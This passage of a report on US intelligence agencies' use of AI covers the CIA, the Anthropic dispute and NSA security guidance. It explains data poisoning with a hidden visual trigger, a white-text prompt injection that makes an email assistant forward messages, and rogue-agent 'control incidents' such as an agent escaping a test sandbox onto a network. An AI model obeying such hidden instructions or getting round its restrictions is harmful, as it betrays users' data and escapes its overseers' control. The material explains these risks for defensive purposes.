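None of the four reproduces Ellis's own sentence about the report. His quoted remarks suggest human involvement in general. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Politico quoted him as saying that humans would make the key decisions. But those remarks were about future plans, not this report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, but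 it appeared eight days after the speech and offers no further evidence. The safest conclusion is that AI wrote the text. It is unknown whether an officer chose the sources, edited the draft or approved it.

An attendee's account in Legal Tech Monitor (2026) called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that recruits and runs spies. That directorate mostly reports what its sources said, while the Directorate of Analysis assesses what events mean. If the attendee was right, the AI may have turned an officer's notes into a standard report, which is a much smaller step than writing an assessment.

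Ellis's assistants would go further, helping to draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He described these tasks as basic, but drafting a conclusion is hard to separate from the thinking behind it. An analyst who starts from a machine's judgment may not bother to argue against it.

Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Raman had forecast agents a year earlier, but Ellis added a timetable and the idea that officers would manage them. An officer with ten agents can't check every source they read, so sampling, automated checks and good logs would have to replace the step-by-step checks that work for one summary.

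### Depending on one company

Ellis also said that the "whims of a single company" must not limit the CIA's use of AI and that the agency wanted several suppliers. He didn't name a company, but he obviously meant Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. In August a California judge found the label to be unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a federal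 appeals court in Washington, considering a different legal rule, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

It is unclear whether the CIA uses Claude today. The agency is outside the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's label doesn't directly bind it, but Trump addressed his order to federal agencies in general. The administration was divided in early September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

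The NSA does belong to the Defense Department, and parts of it were still using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model months after the order. They lost access in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A week later the government agreed to lift export controls on Mythos 5 and another model, and Kelley and DiMolfetta expected users to regain access to both (2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). It is not clear whether the NSA did.

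Ellis is right that an agency needs alternatives, but he describes only half of the risk. Anthropic limited how its models could be used, and the president ordered agencies to stop using them altogether. A second supplier protects analysts whether a company restricts its models or the government bans them. Switching still takes work, since the agency must test the new model on its own languages and reports, and analysts have to learn what mistakes it makes.

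### "Smart risks" and the reorganized CIA

On 30 June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said at an Amazon Web Services conference that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said there was no risk-free way to adopt new technology, so the CIA had to move fast (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

Raman had also wanted speed, saying in April 2025 that the CIA should move "as aggressively and assertively as possible, but also with care". For her, that care included making governance and evaluation a permanent part of her strategy. Ratcliffe said that good intelligence would always need human judgment, but he didn't explain in his speech how the CIA tests its AI tools or decides whether a risk is smart.

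His plan to correct course depends on noticing mistakes. A program crash is easy to notice, but a flawed assessment of a foreign leader's intentions may look reasonable for years, and events may never prove it wrong. Experiments in using AI for analysis therefore need deliberate checks, such as having a second team answer the same question without AI.

Ratcliffe's clearest evidence that the CIA was moving faster came from its purchasing. Buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The new goal is to complete most purchases within six months, and the CIA had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. He didn't say how many involved AI, or what had happened to the nine-month assessment.

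He also announced that the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which had housed Raman's office, had become the Directorate of Mission Systems. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the directorate gave up offensive cyber operations and open-source work to focus on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Cyber operations moved to a new mission center. Neither the speech nor FedScoop's report mentions the AI office. It may have stayed in the renamed directorate because it would fit well with data services, but this is a guess. The open-source work, where the CIA's generative AI began, is now elsewhere in the agency.

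By September the emphasis had also moved from training staff to changing the mix of people employed. Ellis said on 8 September that competition with China required a more technology-focused workforce, MeriTalk reported.

### The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency

In September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), along with the CIA, as reorganizing to adopt AI quickly.

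The NSA's planned AI mission center makes AI more prominent there than at the CIA, whose new mission center is for cyber operations. General Joshua Rudd's September announcement was about organizational structure, so it is hard to tell which tools NSA analysts will get or what a person will have to check. Those details matter at least as much at the NSA as at the CIA, because signals intelligence involves huge quantities of foreign speech and text, so analysts depend heavily on sorting and translation, where mistakes are hardest to see.

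The DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, told the April conference that a recent purchase under a flexible contracting method had taken only 40 days, according to SCSP. Speakers there also said that having technical experts work directly with military commands can get tools such as the chatbot ChatDIA into use in as little as three months.

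## Securing AI systems and testing new models at the NSA

Foreign spies could steal or sabotage any AI tool that analysts use. The NSA's AI Security Center, called the Super Intelligence Security Center since 2026, works to prevent this in national security systems and the defense industry. Hospitals and banks can follow its advice, but protecting them is outside its mission. On the center's web page, the NSA warns that adversaries are already testing tools against AI systems to gain "a military and economic advantage". The NSA doesn't name the adversaries there, but the Associated Press linked the center's 2023 launch to China and Russia.

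### How attackers can turn an AI system

The NSA defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

A system learns the wrong thing when someone poisons its training data. Suppose a contractor trains a model to recognize military vehicles in photos collected online. An adversary posts several hundred photos of tanks with a small yellow square on the hull, captioned as trucks. The model does well on ordinary test photos, but it may label any tank with a yellow square a truck.

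Manipulated inputs can make a sound model do the wrong thing. For example, an assistant that reads and sends email might open a document containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions without the attacker having to break into the computer.

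An AI system can leak secrets. For example, a model trained on contract files might reproduce a radar's specifications if asked the right question. An attacker could also copy the model's weights, run it without the owner's restrictions, and search at leisure for inputs that fool the original.

Ordinary security software misses many attacks on AI systems. For example, a virus scanner may find no malicious code in a poisoned model, because the flaw lies in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The NSA therefore wants organizations to protect AI systems throughout their life, including their training data, training software and update process.

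### The center's advice, from installation to incident

The center published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024 with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for organizations that run somebody else's AI model on their own servers or in a private cloud, and has little for companies whose staff only use a chatbot through a website.

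Such an organization should first ask the developer for a threat model, which describes the likely attacks and the defenses against them. It should then inspect the model in an isolated environment before connecting it to anything important. Once the model is running, the organization should restrict access to the weights, record the model's inputs and outputs, and bring in outside experts to look for weaknesses. It should repeat the full evaluation before installing a new version, since an update that fixes one problem can change the model's behavior elsewhere.

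The second sheet, *AI Data Security*, followed in May 2025. It covers poisoned data, the risks of obtaining data from others, and "data drift", which occurs when the world changes and the training data no longer reflects it. For instance, a model trained on last year's network traffic may treat a harmless new program as an attack. Drift can happen without an adversary, but it can look like poisoning, so the organization has to investigate to tell which problem it has.

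One of the sheet's main recommendations is to check that nobody has altered a dataset. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The publisher posts the code, and the contractor downloads the file, computes the code again and compares the two. Changing even one pixel produces a different code, so a match means the contractor has the file the publisher hashed.

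A match doesn't show that the data was good to begin with. If the yellow-square photos were already in the file, the codes will still match. An attacker who controls the publisher's website could also replace both the file and the code. The agencies therefore also recommend digital signatures, which let the contractor confirm that the code came from the publisher.

Very large image collections are harder to check because many are only lists of web links. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web addresses on such a list and put new pictures there. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for $60. If the list includes a hash for each picture, the contractor can discard any that no longer match. The contractor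 will also lose some harmless pictures, such as those a website has resized, but that loss is usually acceptable for a military system.

The October 2026 guidance deals with "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. These can happen without an outside attacker. In its press release, the NSA gives the examples of an agent that gets around network restrictions, moves sensitive data or exploits a security flaw to gain access. The center wrote the guidance's ten practices with CISA, the Commerce Department's AI center and others, mainly for incidents during training and testing.

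The practices described in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Suppose a team asks an agent to repair a program inside a sealed test environment, and the agent finds a way onto the company network. A prepared team has already decided who may shut the agent down and has an alarm for unexpected connections. The team cuts the connection, saves the logs, and checks every machine the agent reached before restoring anything. If it just deleted the agent and started again, it might never learn what the agent had changed.

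All three documents are voluntary. The NSA says it "strongly encourage[s]" organizations to adopt the October practices, but it can't penalize a company for ignoring them. An agency can make such advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 also allowed the NSA's director to issue binding directives to agencies that run national security systems, but none of the three documents is such a directive.

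Congress has wanted the center to do more than publish advice. The Senate Intelligence Committee's authorization bill for 2025 proposed a test facility at the center where academics and companies could study the security of commercial models, with the vendors' consent. The intelligence authorization act of December 2025 directed the NSA to produce guidance on weaknesses in advanced AI and its supply chains, with a focus on theft and sabotage by foreign states. This guidance concerns the AI companies themselves, which appeared in the center's earlier sheets mostly as suppliers to other organizations.

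### From advice to testing

When Tahira Mammen and Vinh Nguyen discussed AI on the agency's podcast in 2024, the center had published only advice. That October, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 gave the center 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much an AI model could help with cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the center met that deadline. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

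The NSA's interest in testing outlasted the memorandum. By late August the agency had a key role in a new voluntary program for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

The word "all" may be inaccurate for a voluntary program, because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. The tests could therefore miss the models that matter most. Without a list of participants, an outsider can't tell whether a new model passed the tests or was never tested.

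The NSA's usual partner in this work is the Commerce Department's AI center, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center works openly with companies on standards, while the NSA knows which attacks foreign governments use and can test a model against them without revealing that knowledge. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks and uses commercial AI itself, so a model that is very good at finding security flaws could help its hackers as well as threaten the systems it defends.

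It is also unclear which part of the NSA does the testing. DiMolfetta attributes the role to the agency, not to the Super Intelligence Security Center. The center's 2024 orders make it a plausible candidate, but the role could also belong to General Rudd's planned AI mission center.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The results of testing became public in the field of cryptography. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a common method, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, and elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods that use other mathematics.

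On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had reported them to the government. The weaknesses had always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

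Neither the government nor the companies named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) collected the clues outsiders had found in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. One cryptographer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Another, Bruce Schneier, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken. Both accounts remain unconfirmed.

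Cryptographers call a curve "broken" when it no longer gives the promised protection, even if attacking it is still impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If a new method needed only 2<sup>100</sup>, the curve would count as broken, yet a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still take about 40,000 years to complete the attack. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the companies could find a real weakness while the experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

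On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to those papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the new weaknesses were unrelated to the papers. The distinction matters because a serious flaw in lattices would undermine the systems that the NSA wants everyone to adopt.

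The NSA's guidance is mainly for national security systems and their contractors. Operators should list the encryption they use, replace older protocols and decide what to do with equipment they can't update. They should also remove several methods the government has not approved for these systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA does not claim that those methods are broken. It suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap.

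Part of this is mandatory, because new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The requirement predates the warning and does not bind private companies outside this market. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, nevertheless backed a faster transition. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own transitions in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

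Upgrading encryption quickly matters even if no practical attack exists. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later, and an upgrade won't protect messages they have already copied. The 2025 data sheet also recommended quantum-resistant signatures for AI datasets, because an attacker who can forge a publisher's signature can pass off poisoned data as genuine.

The warning came from the NSA as a whole, and neither the joint statement nor the main press accounts credit the AI center with it. The agency was approving encryption for classified systems long before it began working on AI security.

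### Pauses and held-back models

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on Axios on 6 December, that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce center that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei wrote that the administration asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

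Reuters largely confirmed this part of the story within a day. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a copy of the Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI pointed to its joint statement with Anthropic, which neither confirms nor denies a pause.

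The NSA is also considering rules that would go further, according to the same sources. People at AI companies might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the NSA might see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled cryptography exports, so the NSA may not be able to impose such rules by itself.

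VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. But he named no models, companies or dates, and he attributed the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA. Reuters did not report the rejections. The claim of a wider practice of holding back models comes only from one journalist's unnamed sources, so it has much less support than the pause in cryptography, which is fairly well established.

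VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". He argues that no other federal agency has the skills to test the best models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis. Some officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and a published method would help attackers long before every bank and government office had upgraded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that officials are right to decide who sees what and when.

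Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in cryptography were the same, the delay would already equal about two-thirds of it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

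The risk of theft is a better reason to guard the results than to stop the research. A pause keeps China from stealing a method that nobody has found yet, but it also keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first. A pause makes more sense if the companies' security is poor. They say they have tightened it, but outsiders cannot check this.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American encryption and breaks foreign encryption, and the two often use the same mathematics. If it saw every discovery first, it could warn the public or keep the weakness secret for its own use. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian argues that it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. He recalls the 2014 Heartbleed flaw, which exposed passwords and encryption keys. Bloomberg reported that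 the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The NSA denied this, and the public could not check because the record was classified.

To its credit, the NSA did warn the public in this case, and sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. But secrecy about a method of attack is much easier to defend than secrecy about the rules for holding back a model. The government could disclose how many models it has held back, for how long and on whose authority without helping anyone break a code. Rivals might guess which company a figure referred to, since there are so few leading AI companies, but that is a minor harm compared with letting officials block a product under rules that nobody outside can read.
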